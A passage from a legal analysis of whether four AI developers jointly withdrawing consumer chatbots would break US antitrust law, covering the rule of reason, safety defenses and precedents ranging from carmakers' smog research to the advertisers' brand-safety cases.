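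The firms might also gain from the agreement. Suppose C also owns a search engine that has been losing users to chatbots. A rise of about 1 percent in the rest of C's sales would replace the $4 billion it gave up. And if competition had made consumer assistants unprofitable, a joint exit would end the losses for all four firms without sending any firm's customers to another. A judge could not rule out such motives without the detailed inquiry that the per se rule exists to avoid.

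Some judges might choose a middle course, called a "quick look". If anyone with a basic grasp of economics can see that an agreement probably harms competition, the judge skips the usual market study and asks the defendants to justify it. The four firms could then defend their agreement, but they would still need a justification that counts under antitrust law.

### Refusing to serve the public

The legal category of group boycott is narrower than the everyday meaning, which would cover four companies that refuse to serve the public. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send x-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether patients needed treatment. The Supreme Court said that courts have generally applied the per se rule only when firms with market power boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. It condemned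 the dentists' agreement under the rule of reason instead.

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) involved a typical boycott. Dress makers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, so that the shops would drop the copies. The withdrawing AI firms have no such aim. The public could do nothing to bring them back, and their withdrawal would push millions of customers toward a rival. The answer would change if the firms offered to return on certain terms, because the per se rule also covers sellers who jointly withhold a service until they are paid more, as a group of Washington trial lawyers once did.

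The bigger danger comes from the outsider. The four firms need it to stay small, so they would be tempted to add a clause denying it their best models, or one refusing to supply businesses that use those models to build consumer chatbots. Either clause would closely resemble the dress makers' scheme.

Madhavi Singh has raised a related concern about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. The group included Google and the security company CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms. Singh warns that the arrangement could be a per se illegal refusal to deal, because members can secure their products before their rivals can. The warning is stronger if the members helped decide whom to exclude, since a developer that decides alone who may use its model is in a much better legal position.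 Because Singh's concern is about excluded competitors, it applies to how the four firms treat the outsider, and hardly at all to the subscribers they stop serving.

### Three versions of the agreement

The firms' lawyers might try to avoid per se treatment by making the promise part of a larger arrangement. The terms in this table are invented, and the classifications are estimates.

| Version | Terms | Likely classification |
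|---|---|---|
| Bare promise | For five years, none of the four offers a consumer assistant | Per se illegal, very probably |
| Joint laboratory | The four fund a science laboratory for $500 million a year and accept limits on competing with it | Rule of reason for limits that protect the laboratory; per se illegal for a general ban on consumer assistants |
| Professional code | An engineers' association forbids members to build consumer assistants | Uncertain, but probably per se illegal if the four firms are behind the code |

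### The joint laboratory

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that supports a larger, lawful collaboration, and courts judge it under the rule of reason. The Ninth Circuit's *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021) sets out the test that the judge in *Buist* would have to follow. AMN, an agency that supplied hospitals with travel nurses, passed some of the requests it could not fill to a rival, Aya. In return, Aya promised not to solicit AMN's employees. In 2015 Aya began recruiting them, the relationship broke down, and Aya sued, arguing that the promise was illegal.

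The Ninth Circuit asked whether the promise was subordinate to a separate, legitimate transaction and reasonably necessary to make that transaction work. The promise qualified as ancillary because AMN would have been less willing to share its work with a rival that might hire away its staff, and the sharing brought hospitals more nurses. Aya then lost under the rule of reason because it could not show substantial harm to competition.

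A court would automatically condemn a bare promise to withdraw, because the promise supports no other transaction. The joint laboratory is a harder case. Suppose the four firms pool engineers, data and chips to build AI that designs new materials, and one clause forbids members to put the laboratory's models into consumer assistants. Without that clause, A might hold back its best methods for fear that B would use them in a chatbot and take A's subscribers. AMN had a similar worry about its staff. A second clause, forbidding members to sell a competing materials-design system while the laboratory operates, has a fair chance of avoiding automatic condemnation for similar reasons.

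A third clause requires every member to close its consumer assistant, including any built entirely on its own technology. The firms would be giving up $19 billion in annual sales to support a $500 million project, so it would be hard to call the closure subordinate to the laboratory. The laboratory could also design materials while its members sold chatbots.

The firms might answer that members would otherwise keep their best engineers and chips for their consumer products. A less restrictive solution would be to require each member to contribute a fixed number of both. But the Ninth Circuit said courts should leave the search for less restrictive alternatives to the rule-of-reason stage, so a plaintiff could not get the clause condemned automatically just by proposing one. A stronger argument would be that the closure has little to do with the laboratory.

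The timing of the agreement also matters. In *Blackburn v. Sweeney* (1995), former partners had agreed not to advertise in each other's territory. Another appeals court held the agreement illegal per se, partly because they made it while dissolving their partnership, so it could not help them produce anything together. If A, B, C and D agreed to withdraw in March and founded their laboratory in June, the laboratory would look like an afterthought.

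*Topco* is an obstacle even for a well-drafted laboratory agreement. Chief Justice Burger argued in dissent that the supermarkets' territories were ancillary to a lawful joint venture, and appeals courts have since moved toward that view. One wrote in *Rothery Storage v. Atlas Van Lines* (1986) that later Supreme Court decisions had effectively overruled *Topco* to the extent that it condemned all restraints between competitors. But the Supreme Court relied on *Topco* again in 1990, in the bar-course case. Congress's statute on joint research also excludes agreements that allocate markets or restrict what members may sell, so the firms could not count on it to protect the third clause.

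### The professional code

O'Keefe starts from *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), in which the Supreme Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for lawyers but suggested in a footnote that it might treat some practices differently when professionals adopt them. From this footnote and later cases, O'Keefe derives three conditions for rule-of-reason review. A professional body must issue the rule, the rule must not directly affect price or the level of output, and it must be meant to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the quality of the work.

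The model agreement fails the first condition because four companies made it. An engineers' association could adopt the same ban in its code of ethics. But if the companies had drafted the ban and their employees had voted to adopt it, a court would probably treat it as the companies' own agreement. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on private regulation of AI, treats antitrust as the central limit on such bodies and recommends transparent procedures and due process. A code that binds only engineers would also leave companies free to hire people who had not agreed to it.

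The second condition is the hardest to meet. O'Keefe compares his rule against unsafe AI to a doctors' rule against unscientific treatments. Under such a rule, a patient can still see the same doctor and receive a treatment that works. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has likewise told a computer engineer not to write software that would understate pollution from power plants. Its ruling concerned a fault in one program and did not stop anyone from writing software for power plants. Even if O'Keefe is right that refusing to make a defective product does not set a level of output, refusing to make a whole category of product may not be as harmless.

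The firms have a stronger argument on the third condition. Users can't easily tell whether an assistant is manipulating them, and its developer may know much more about the risk. There was a similar gap in knowledge in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), where the Supreme Court ordered a full rule-of-reason review of dentists' restrictions on advertising because patients find it hard to judge dental services. But O'Keefe notes that the benefit must go to the product's consumers. The danger that unsafe AI poses to everyone else, which is much of the case for withdrawal, does not count as the market failure. And if the problem is that users lack information, a warning or published test results would address it and leave them free to choose.

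An agreement that escapes the per se rule can still be condemned under the rule of reason. The American Medical Association's code told physicians not to associate professionally with people who practiced unscientific medicine, and the association applied this to chiropractors. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), an appeals court declined to apply the per se rule because the association's concern for patients raised questions of enough "delicacy and novelty". The association then lost under the rule of reason, and the same appeals court affirmed in 1990.

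A code would have its best chance of avoiding automatic condemnation if independent experts wrote it after open hearings and it barred only assistants that failed stated safety tests. But any developer whose assistant passed could keep selling it to the public, so the code would no longer be an agreement to withdraw from the consumer market.

### Safety tests and technical standards

Joint safety work carries much less legal risk than an agreement to withdraw assistants, because it usually leaves each company free to decide what to sell. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models, and neither promised to keep a model off the market if it did badly. Felstead thinks that testing each other's models for weaknesses, sharing incident reports and jointly building models for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that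 courts would probably uphold most of this work under the rule of reason. The main risk is that companies might exchange commercial secrets, such as release dates or planned prices.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products. It also noted that most lower courts apply the rule of reason when private associations set standards, because standards based on objective expert judgment can help competition. This supports O'Keefe, because it means competitors can sometimes agree not to make a particular kind of product without falling under the per se rule.

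But the Court also expected procedures that keep members with an economic interest from biasing the result. In that case, steel companies had filled an association's annual meeting with recruits who voted to keep plastic electrical conduit, which competed with steel conduit, out of a widely used building code. The company that had organized the vote lost in court.

A, B, C and D could present their agreement as a standard by declaring that no assistant is safe enough for the public. A court would probably ask what an assistant had to do to meet the standard. If the standard limited how often an assistant could give dangerous medical advice, A could improve its product and return to the market, and the outsider could meet the same limit. If no assistant could ever meet the standard, it would amount to a quota of zero.

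## Defending the agreement on safety grounds in a US court

If the judge does not condemn the agreement automatically, A, B, C and D can defend it under the rule of reason. Courts usually apply that rule in three stages, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018) and repeated in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The plaintiff must first prove that the agreement substantially harms competition. The firms must then show a "procompetitive rationale", meaning a way the agreement helps competition. If they can, the plaintiff may still win by showing that the firms could reasonably have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition. In the Ninth Circuit, where *Buist* is pending, a judge who finds no such alternative must also weigh the harm against the benefit.

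Companies favor the rule of reason because plaintiffs usually fail at its first stage. Professors who filed a brief in *Alston* counted 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977, and in 809 of them the plaintiff had failed to prove a substantial harm to competition. A plaintiff suing the four firms could probably prove such harm.

### How much competition the agreement removes

Plaintiffs usually begin by defining a market, which is a group of products that customers treat as substitutes. Here they would propose consumer AI assistants sold in the United States. The firms would want a wider market that includes search engines, tutoring services and reference apps. If those services brought in $180 billion a year, the four firms' assistants would account for 9.5 percent of the wider market.

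Economists often settle such disputes by asking whether a single company that owned every product in the proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent. Suppose each subscription costs $80 a year to serve and sells for $200, so a monopolist with 100 million subscribers earns $12 billion a year. Raising the price to $210 would increase its profit unless more than 7.7 million subscribers left. In the earlier example, a 30 percent price rise went with a 20 percent fall in subscriptions. At that rate, a 5 percent rise would drive away about 3.3 million subscribers, so the narrow market passes this test.

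The four firms have 95 percent of that market. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Here it is 40² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 2,750. Under the federal agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Once the four firms leave, the outsider has the whole market and the index reaches its maximum of 10,000.

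The plaintiffs may not need to define the market so precisely. In *American Express*, the Court noted that it had condemned some agreements between competitors without a precise market definition, because the harm was clear from the agreements' actual effects. Here the main effect would be a collapse in supply. The table generously assumes that the outsider doubles its subscriptions every year and that Americans would otherwise have held 100 million throughout.

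| Year of the agreement | Outsider's subscriptions | Subscriptions missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 million | 95 million |
| 2 | 10 million | 90 million |
| 3 | 20 million | 80 million |
| 4 | 40 million | 60 million |
| 5 | 80 million | 20 million |

Over five years, Americans go without 345 million subscription-years. At the earlier estimate of $50 in lost value per subscription per year, the loss is $17.25 billion, even if the outsider never raises its price.

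In *Rothery Storage*, the moving companies that had made the agreement held at most 6 percent of their market. Judge Bork reasoned that if they cut back, the companies with the other 94 percent would "simply take over the abandoned business". If the four AI firms withdrew, competitors with only 5 percent of the market would have to take over the other 95 percent.

The developers could reply that new competitors would arrive quickly, perhaps by building assistants on models that anyone can download. This is their best argument at the first stage, but it undermines their reason for making the agreement. The agreement cannot keep the public away from AI if newcomers replace the four assistants, so it achieves its purpose only if it harms competition.

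### Defenses the Supreme Court has rejected

The most important case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that engineers under pressure to offer the lowest price would do worse work, and that awarding contracts to the lowest bidder regardless of quality would endanger the public.

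The trial judge never decided whether this was true, because he thought it made no difference. The Supreme Court agreed. It said that under the rule of reason, a court must decide whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and a defendant cannot win by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. The Court called the society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Engineers often work on projects that affect public safety, but the Court said an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

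Five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the bidding ban was illegal but wanted to leave more room for professional ethics. He objected to the suggestion that the Sherman Act forbids any ethical rule whose overall effect is anticompetitive.

*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved a more sympathetic cause. About a hundred private lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly represented poor people accused of crimes, and the city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. In 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the fees went up, and within weeks the city raised them. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the higher ones had given poor defendants better lawyers. It still held the boycott illegal, saying that the "social justifications"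 for it "do not make it any less unlawful".

A developer who says that competition pushes companies to release chatbots before they are safe makes the same argument as the engineers. One who says that the public will be better off without chatbots is closer to the trial lawyers, although the developers are not asking for more money. In *Alston*, the Court applied both cases to college sports, where the NCAA had defended its limits on athletes' pay partly by citing the social value of higher education. All nine justices held that a request for special treatment on such grounds is "properly addressed to Congress". Congress has granted some such requests, including those of farmers' cooperatives and newspapers.

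The developers could try to distinguish the 1978 case by arguing that their product is dangerous however many companies sell it, whereas the engineers argued that competition led to unsafe work. But each developer could stop selling the product alone and needs a promise from the others only to avoid losing customers to them, so the agreement is still a way of escaping competition.

The Court has also rejected the argument that customers will choose badly. The Indiana dentists who withheld x-rays from insurers said that insurers relying on x-rays alone might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court found no good evidence of this. It added that the dentists were really claiming that a free market would lead customers to make unwise and even dangerous choices, which it called another frontal assault on the Sherman Act. A court would give the same answer to a developer who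 wanted to protect people from their own taste for chatbots.

Felstead doubts that a court would accept safety as a procompetitive justification for an AI pause, even under the rule of reason. One expert who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that the engineers' case arguably stops courts from weighing benefits unrelated to competition against harm to competition. The expert feared that if courts did this for safety, they would be asked to do the same for many other social goals.

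Another of the Chamber's experts thought that the rule of reason could handle "the current need for legitimate cooperation", but warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The two experts disagree less than they seem to, because the cooperation the second has in mind would leave companies competing. Both experts were unnamed and answered briefly. On either view, an agreement to leave the market would be harder to defend than the slower releases the experts were asked about.

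### Safety as a better product

The firms' lawyers would therefore try to describe safety as something that customers want and competition provides. The antitrust lawyer Jarod Bona quotes the court's own statement in the engineers' case that Congress expected competition to produce "better goods and services" as well as lower prices. An assistant that does not manipulate its users is a better assistant, so an agreement that made assistants safer could count as helping customers.

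*Alston* gives some support to this approach. The trial judge accepted that some limits on athletes' pay might help college sports by keeping them distinct from professional sports, which gives fans more choice. But the judge also demanded evidence, and the NCAA's only economics expert on consumer demand had studied none of the standard measures of it. He had interviewed people connected with the NCAA and its schools, chosen by the NCAA's lawyers. The judge struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and tutoring, because nothing showed that fans cared about them.

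Developers could probably produce better evidence than that. They might show through surveys that people would pay more for an assistant that had passed independent safety tests. This would help them defend an agreement on testing but not a withdrawal, because nobody gets a safer assistant when the four firms stop selling assistants.

### Users who cannot judge the product

A variation on the quality argument is that if people can't tell a manipulative assistant from an honest one, competition may reward the wrong developers. The firms' best precedent for this is *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). About three quarters of California's dentists belonged to the association, whose ethical code banned false or misleading advertising. In practice the association also stopped members from advertising discounts without detailed disclosures and from making claims about the quality of their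 work. The FTC treated the restrictions as plainly harmful. The Supreme Court voted five to four to order a fuller review, because the restrictions might have protected patients from misleading claims. The Ninth Circuit then ruled for the association, finding that the FTC had not proved harm to competition.

The dental association restricted what its members said about their services, but patients could still see a dentist. The association argued that the restrictions would help patients make better choices. The four firms might use the same reasoning to defend a joint rule against advertising an assistant as a safe substitute for a therapist without test results to support the claim. But a withdrawal gives users no information about which assistants are safe, and it removes nearly all the choices they could make with that information.

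The firms might answer that information won't help if an assistant is good enough at manipulation. Users who have read a warning may trust the assistant anyway, and its developer may not know what the assistant is doing. This is a serious argument for regulation, but as a defense in court it amounts to saying that people would be better off if they could not buy the product. The Court rejected that argument in the dentists' x-ray case.

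One appeals court has allowed a limited defense based on health and safety. In *Wilk*, the chiropractors' case, the Seventh Circuit said in 1983 that the American Medical Association could defend its boycott by proving that its concern for scientific patient care was genuine, objectively reasonable and the dominant motive for the boycott, and that nothing less restrictive of competition would have adequately addressed that concern. After a trial, the judge found that the concern was genuine and the dominant motive, but the association lost because it could not show that its view of chiropractic had been reasonable for the whole boycott, or that a less restrictive response would not have worked.

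Other courts don't have to follow *Wilk*, which concerned a profession, but it shows what developers might have to prove even before a sympathetic judge. Many people would question their motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. C would have the most trouble proving that safety was its main reason for agreeing, because it has a search engine to protect.

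### Harm to people who are not customers

The usual argument for making AI safer has little to do with customers. Suppose assistants cause $10 billion of harm a year to people who don't use them, such as victims of fraud that criminals commit with an assistant's help. Subscribers would lose at most $4.75 billion a year if the four assistants disappeared, so the country as a whole would gain. But a court applying the engineers' case would probably count the subscribers' loss and ignore the larger gain to people who don't use assistants. Steelmakers who agreed to produce less steel to reduce air pollution would have the same problem.

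The firms could build on the argument, which Felstead takes seriously, that catastrophic risks call for more leniency, and point out that a catastrophe would also hurt their customers. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. At that value, cutting a person's yearly risk of death by four in a million is worth $52 a year, slightly more than the $50 the average subscriber would lose. Subscribers could therefore gain from a withdrawal that made a catastrophe even a little less likely.

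A judge could still refuse to count the safety benefit, because it would not come from competition and would reach subscribers in the same way as everyone else. The benefit would also be very hard to prove, because no one can measure a four-in-a-million change in risk from closing chatbots. The plaintiffs' experts would point out that the firms would still be building powerful systems for science, which might help someone design a weapon more than a chatbot would. A pause in building dangerous models is at least aimed at that danger.

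### Gains in science, losses in chatbots

The firms could also argue that the agreement would improve competition in another market. Suppose they move engineers and computing power from chatbots to science, and buyers of scientific systems gain $6 billion a year from better products, more than the $4.75 billion that chatbot subscribers lose. The firms would win on these numbers if a court could weigh gains in one market against losses in another, but US law is unsettled on whether it can.

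In *Alston*, the athletes lost money in the market for their labor, and the NCAA claimed a benefit for fans in the market for college sports. The lower courts weighed one against the other. The American Antitrust Institute told the U.S. Supreme Court that this was a mistake, but the athletes had not objected, so the justices expressed no view. The Court had earlier refused to weigh harm in one market against benefits in another when it reviewed a bank merger in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), and it took the same position on agreements between competitors in *Topco*. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit, in a case about McDonald's franchises that had agreed not to hire one another's workers, said that benefits to consumers could not justify harm to workers.

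Even a judge who allowed the comparison would want to know why the scientific gains depend on the agreement. If scientific AI is a good business, A has a reason to move engineers into it whatever B does. The agreement might also leave less money for science, because the four firms would give up $19 billion a year in sales, some of which presumably pays for research. The argument would work better for a joint laboratory, where the firms could point to a project that none would have built alone.

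### Less drastic measures

If any justification survived, the plaintiffs would try to show that the firms could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement. In *Alston*, however, the Supreme Court said that companies need not choose the least restrictive option, since a skilled lawyer can always imagine a milder one. The law firm Constantine Cannon, in *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, highlights the Court's description of rules that go too far as "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". In the Ninth Circuit, the plaintiffs' alternative must also be virtually as effective as the original and not cost significantly more.

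The table lists some alternatives to the model agreement, with invented figures for the four firms' 95 million subscriptions.

| Measure | Subscriptions lost | What it would help with | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test results and warnings | None | Users who can't tell which assistants are safe | Users who ignore warnings |
| No long conversations with simulated friends | Few | Emotional dependence | Bad advice and fraud |
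| No accounts for people under 18 | 7.6 million, if minors hold 8 percent | Harm to children | Harm to adults |
| Sale only after a shared safety test | 10 million, while D's assistant is failing | Faults that the test detects | Faults that the test misses |
| Total withdrawal | 95 million | All harm from the four assistants | Harm from the outsider's assistant |

A milder agreement might also be unlawful. If the four firms agreed to refuse teenagers, they would still be agreeing not to serve a group of customers. But the plaintiffs can point to steps each firm could take alone, such as setting its own age limit, as Character.AI did, and publishing its own test results.

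Shared testing is the alternative that would most weaken the firms' defense, because many writers consider it lawful. If companies can easily work together on safety within the law, it is harder for them to explain why they had to close the market. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes that companies develop common safety standards under government supervision, without coordinating on prices or output, while the market rewards companies that exceed the minimum. A comment to the federal agencies from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, describes joint work on standards and safety testing as often procompetitive. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for such work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

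The firms could answer that no test or age limit does what a withdrawal does, because adults would still talk to AI every day under every other measure in the table. This is true, and it might persuade a judge who had accepted reducing catastrophic risk as a benefit. But the plaintiffs' alternatives have to match only the benefits that the firms established at the previous stage. If the judge had accepted only that the agreement protects users who can't judge an assistant's quality, warnings and published tests would protect them well enough.

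The breadth of the agreement would also count against it. In the engineers' case, the Court objected that the bidding ban applied however simple the project or sophisticated the client. The model agreement likewise makes no distinction between a lonely teenager and an accountant who wants help with a spreadsheet, and it lasts five years even if someone finds a way to make assistants safe in the first year.

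The U.S. Supreme Court left the engineers free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, and the judge in *Alston* struck down only some of the NCAA's limits on athletes' pay. A judge might likewise forbid the four firms to withdraw together but let them keep testing one another's assistants and publishing the results.

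## Earlier American industries that agreed to hold back

Competing American companies have agreed several times to limit a product or practice for a stated public purpose. Courts have ruled on few of these agreements. Most disputes ended in settlements, in which companies accept conditions without a ruling on whether they broke the law. One agreement lasted sixty years with no known challenge. This history therefore shows more about which agreements enforcers choose to challenge than about what the law forbids.

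### Carmakers and smog

In 1953 the American carmakers agreed to research exhaust pollution together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had used the program to delay pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing or installing the devices or in buying patents from outsiders. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* noted when the department sued that the federal government had encouraged the companies to cooperate.

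An agreement like that protects the slowest firm. Without it, a carmaker with a working device could have advertised it or shown regulators that clean cars were practical, and its rivals would have had to catch up. The companies replied that they had been cooperating to develop the technology faster, according to Pop History Dig, a history website.

The two sides settled in September 1969 without a court deciding who was right, and in October a judge approved the consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). New York City had reason to object, because a consent decree contains no finding of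 guilt that other victims can use in their own lawsuits. It took its objections to the Supreme Court and failed.

The decree was also hard to end. The Justice Department and the carmakers later agreed to let it lapse, but in 1981 the judge withdrew his approval because they had skipped the required procedure. They were still negotiating its terms in 1982.

The smog program is closer to a pacing agreement than to a withdrawal, since the carmakers kept selling cars and allegedly held back an improvement. But the improvement was a safety device, and the model agreement would also discourage safety work, because A would have little commercial reason to develop a safer assistant that it could not sell for five years.

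### Fewer commercials, and none for liquor

From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters kept a voluntary code of standards for television stations. The code limited the number of commercials per hour and the minutes they could fill, so that viewers would not have to sit through too many. The Justice Department sued in 1979.

In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, Judge Harold Greene (1982) held one of the association's advertising rules illegal per se. The rule barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute, so a company with two small products had to buy more airtime than it wanted. Greene left the limits on the minutes and number of commercials for a trial, which never took place. By July 1982 the association had consented, without admitting anything, to the *Final Judgment* (1982), which the U.S. District Court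 for the District of Columbia entered in November.

AI developers could have learned a good deal from a trial, because the people who gained from the code were not the broadcasters' customers. Viewers got fewer interruptions and paid nothing, while advertisers paid for the airtime and had less of it to buy. AI developers face the same difficulty if they want to protect people who don't use assistants in ways that leave subscribers worse off.

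The broadcasters could also profit from their limits. Suppose a station sells twelve minutes of advertising at $80,000 a minute and takes in $960,000. If all the stations cut back to ten minutes and the price rises to $100,000 a minute, each takes in $1 million and has two more minutes for programs. As O'Keefe points out, the four developers would have no such gain from a product they had stopped selling.

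The distillers' trade association gave up radio advertising entirely in 1936 and extended the ban to television in 1948. Its members said they wanted to keep liquor advertising away from children, and they also hoped to discourage Congress from passing its own ban. The association's ban made little difference at first, since the broadcasters' code also prohibited liquor commercials. But it did not apply to brewers and winemakers, who advertised freely while sales of spirits declined. In June 1996 Seagram ran a whisky commercial on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. By November the association had dropped the ban.

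No one seems to have challenged the distillers' ban under antitrust law. Its long survival is only weak evidence that it was legal, because the broadcasters had the best claim and mostly didn't want the advertisements. In form, the ban is the nearest American precedent for a withdrawal agreement, since the distillers agreed to abstain from broadcast advertising entirely and did so for decades. But it restricted only how they advertised whisky, and they continued to sell it.

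The ban also ended the way the model agreement probably would. It had no effective penalty, and it collapsed once one large member decided it would gain more from new customers than from its rivals' restraint. C would face a much stronger temptation, because returning to the consumer market alone would bring it $16 billion a year.

### Two deals with California

In July 2019, as the federal government planned looser rules, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator, to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by about 3.7 percent a year. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry within weeks. In 2020 John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, told Congress that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The head of the division denied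 that politics had played a part.

The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case. That August the companies signed separate contracts with the state. They had agreed on how clean their cars would be, but each could still sell as many as it liked at any price, so the closing of the inquiry is weak evidence of how antitrust law would treat an agreement not to sell a product at all.

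The truck makers' deal was more restrictive. Daimler Truck, International, PACCAR and Volvo make about 99 percent of America's heavy trucks. In July 2023, they and their trade association signed the Clean Truck Partnership with the same California regulator, which had written rules to replace diesel trucks with electric ones. The companies promised to follow those rules, with some changes, even if a court found that California had no power to impose them. An electric truck cost about $400,000 and a comparable diesel truck about $180,000, according to a trucking-industry estimate.

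California needs a federal waiver to set its own vehicle standards, and in June 2025 Congress and the president cancelled the waivers for its truck rules. In August the FTC closed its investigation of the Clean Truck Partnership after the manufacturers promised in writing never to enforce the agreement against one another. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) is the fullest recent account of how a US enforcer views such joint promises.

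The commission objected to the contract's form as well as to its limits on sales. All four rivals had signed one document, so one might have tried to enforce the limits against another. FTC staff used the name "Dead Hand Provision" for the promise to comply whatever the courts decided. If California lost its authority, the rest of the deal would be an agreement between competitors to produce less. The FTC also noted that California's voters had no obvious way to change the terms, and it doubted that the antitrust immunity some state schemes receive would cover such a contract.

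The manufacturers promised not to sign another state agreement that fixed output or emissions and let competitors enforce it, or one with a dead-hand clause. The FTC made no finding on whether they had broken the law, and it kept the right to act later. Nebraska had sued the manufacturers in its own courts in November 2024.

Both clauses would appeal to the four AI developers. A would want to be able to sue C for returning to the consumer market, and all four might want the promise to outlast a change of government. A safer contract would let only the state enforce it and would end if the state lost its authority, but the developers would then have no more assurance than the state could give them.

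*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador, 2025) went beyond the facts of the truck case. It said that environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals "can never justify unlawful collusion", relying on the Supreme Court's decision against the Washington trial lawyers. That reasoning isn't specific to the environment, so a commissioner who accepted it would have to say the same about AI safety.

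### Coal and climate pledges

Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024. The states say the three fund managers together used their large stakes in competing coal companies to make those companies produce less coal, which raised prices. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas let most of the claims go forward.

Largely public evidence satisfied the judge at that stage. The managers had joined climate initiatives, made parallel public commitments, talked to the coal companies' executives and voted alike on disclosure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025). A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true, so the ruling does not mean the managers conspired. But it helps the subscribers in *Buist*, who also rely on public statements.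 A developer that joins a shared safety pledge and then leaves the consumer market when the other signatories do would give plaintiffs similar evidence.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, drop its climate commitments and stop using the threat of selling shares to influence companies, according to NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026). BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case, and in the spring they were asking the judge to dismiss many of the remaining claims.

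The suit also raises a risk for shareholders. Large funds commonly own shares in several AI companies. If one fund pressed A, B, C and D to close their assistants, plaintiffs could argue that it was organizing the withdrawal, much as Toys "R" Us organized the toy makers.

### Common standards for advertisers

In 2019 members of the World Federation of Advertisers, including Mars and Unilever, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to deal with "brand safety", which means keeping a company's advertisements away from content that could embarrass it. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued the federation and several advertisers in 2024, alleging that they had organized a boycott that cost it billions of dollars. The federation shut the alliance down within days.

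Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the suit on March 26, 2026, and did not allow X to refile it. She held that X had not shown an "antitrust injury", a loss of the kind antitrust law exists to prevent. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes her as saying X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X."

Weeks later the FTC and eight states had more success challenging the same standards in the same federal district. They sued WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, agencies that buy advertising space for other companies. The FTC alleged that the agencies had agreed on a common "Brand Safety Floor", below which a website could lose all advertising, and that this kept them from competing to offer clients better brand-safety tools. The agencies settled, and the court approved orders forbidding them to agree on such standards. Omnicom and IPG had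 accepted a similar order in 2025, and Havas, the last of the six big agencies, later did too.

No judge has ruled on the FTC's theory, because all six agencies settled. The commission also had less to prove than X, since a government agency does not have to show that it was injured itself. The subscribers in *Buist* do have to show their own injury, but as customers who say they got a worse product, they claim a more familiar kind of antitrust injury than X did.

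X has appealed. The federation settled with X in July 2026 and promised not to revive the alliance or start a similar one, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). X is still pursuing ten advertisers, and the Justice Department sided with X in August. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* supports neither party but argues that Judge Boyle confused whether the boycott harmed competition with whether X's losses resulted from that harm. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no decision on the appeal. Even if the advertisers win, the appeals court may not address whether competitors can lawfully adopt a shared standard.

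The FTC's complaint suggests that a kind of cooperation most writers on AI consider safe could lead to an antitrust case. Developers who publish one another's test results still compete to do well on the tests. But if they agreed on a common list of what every assistant must refuse to discuss, the commission could argue, as it did about the agencies, that they had stopped competing on safety. The risk would be greatest on subjects such as elections or vaccines, because the commission also accused the agencies of suppressing political views.

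### Which promises survived

The last column of this table is a rough judgment.

| Agreement | What the firms promised | Government's part | Outcome | Likeness to a withdrawal agreement |
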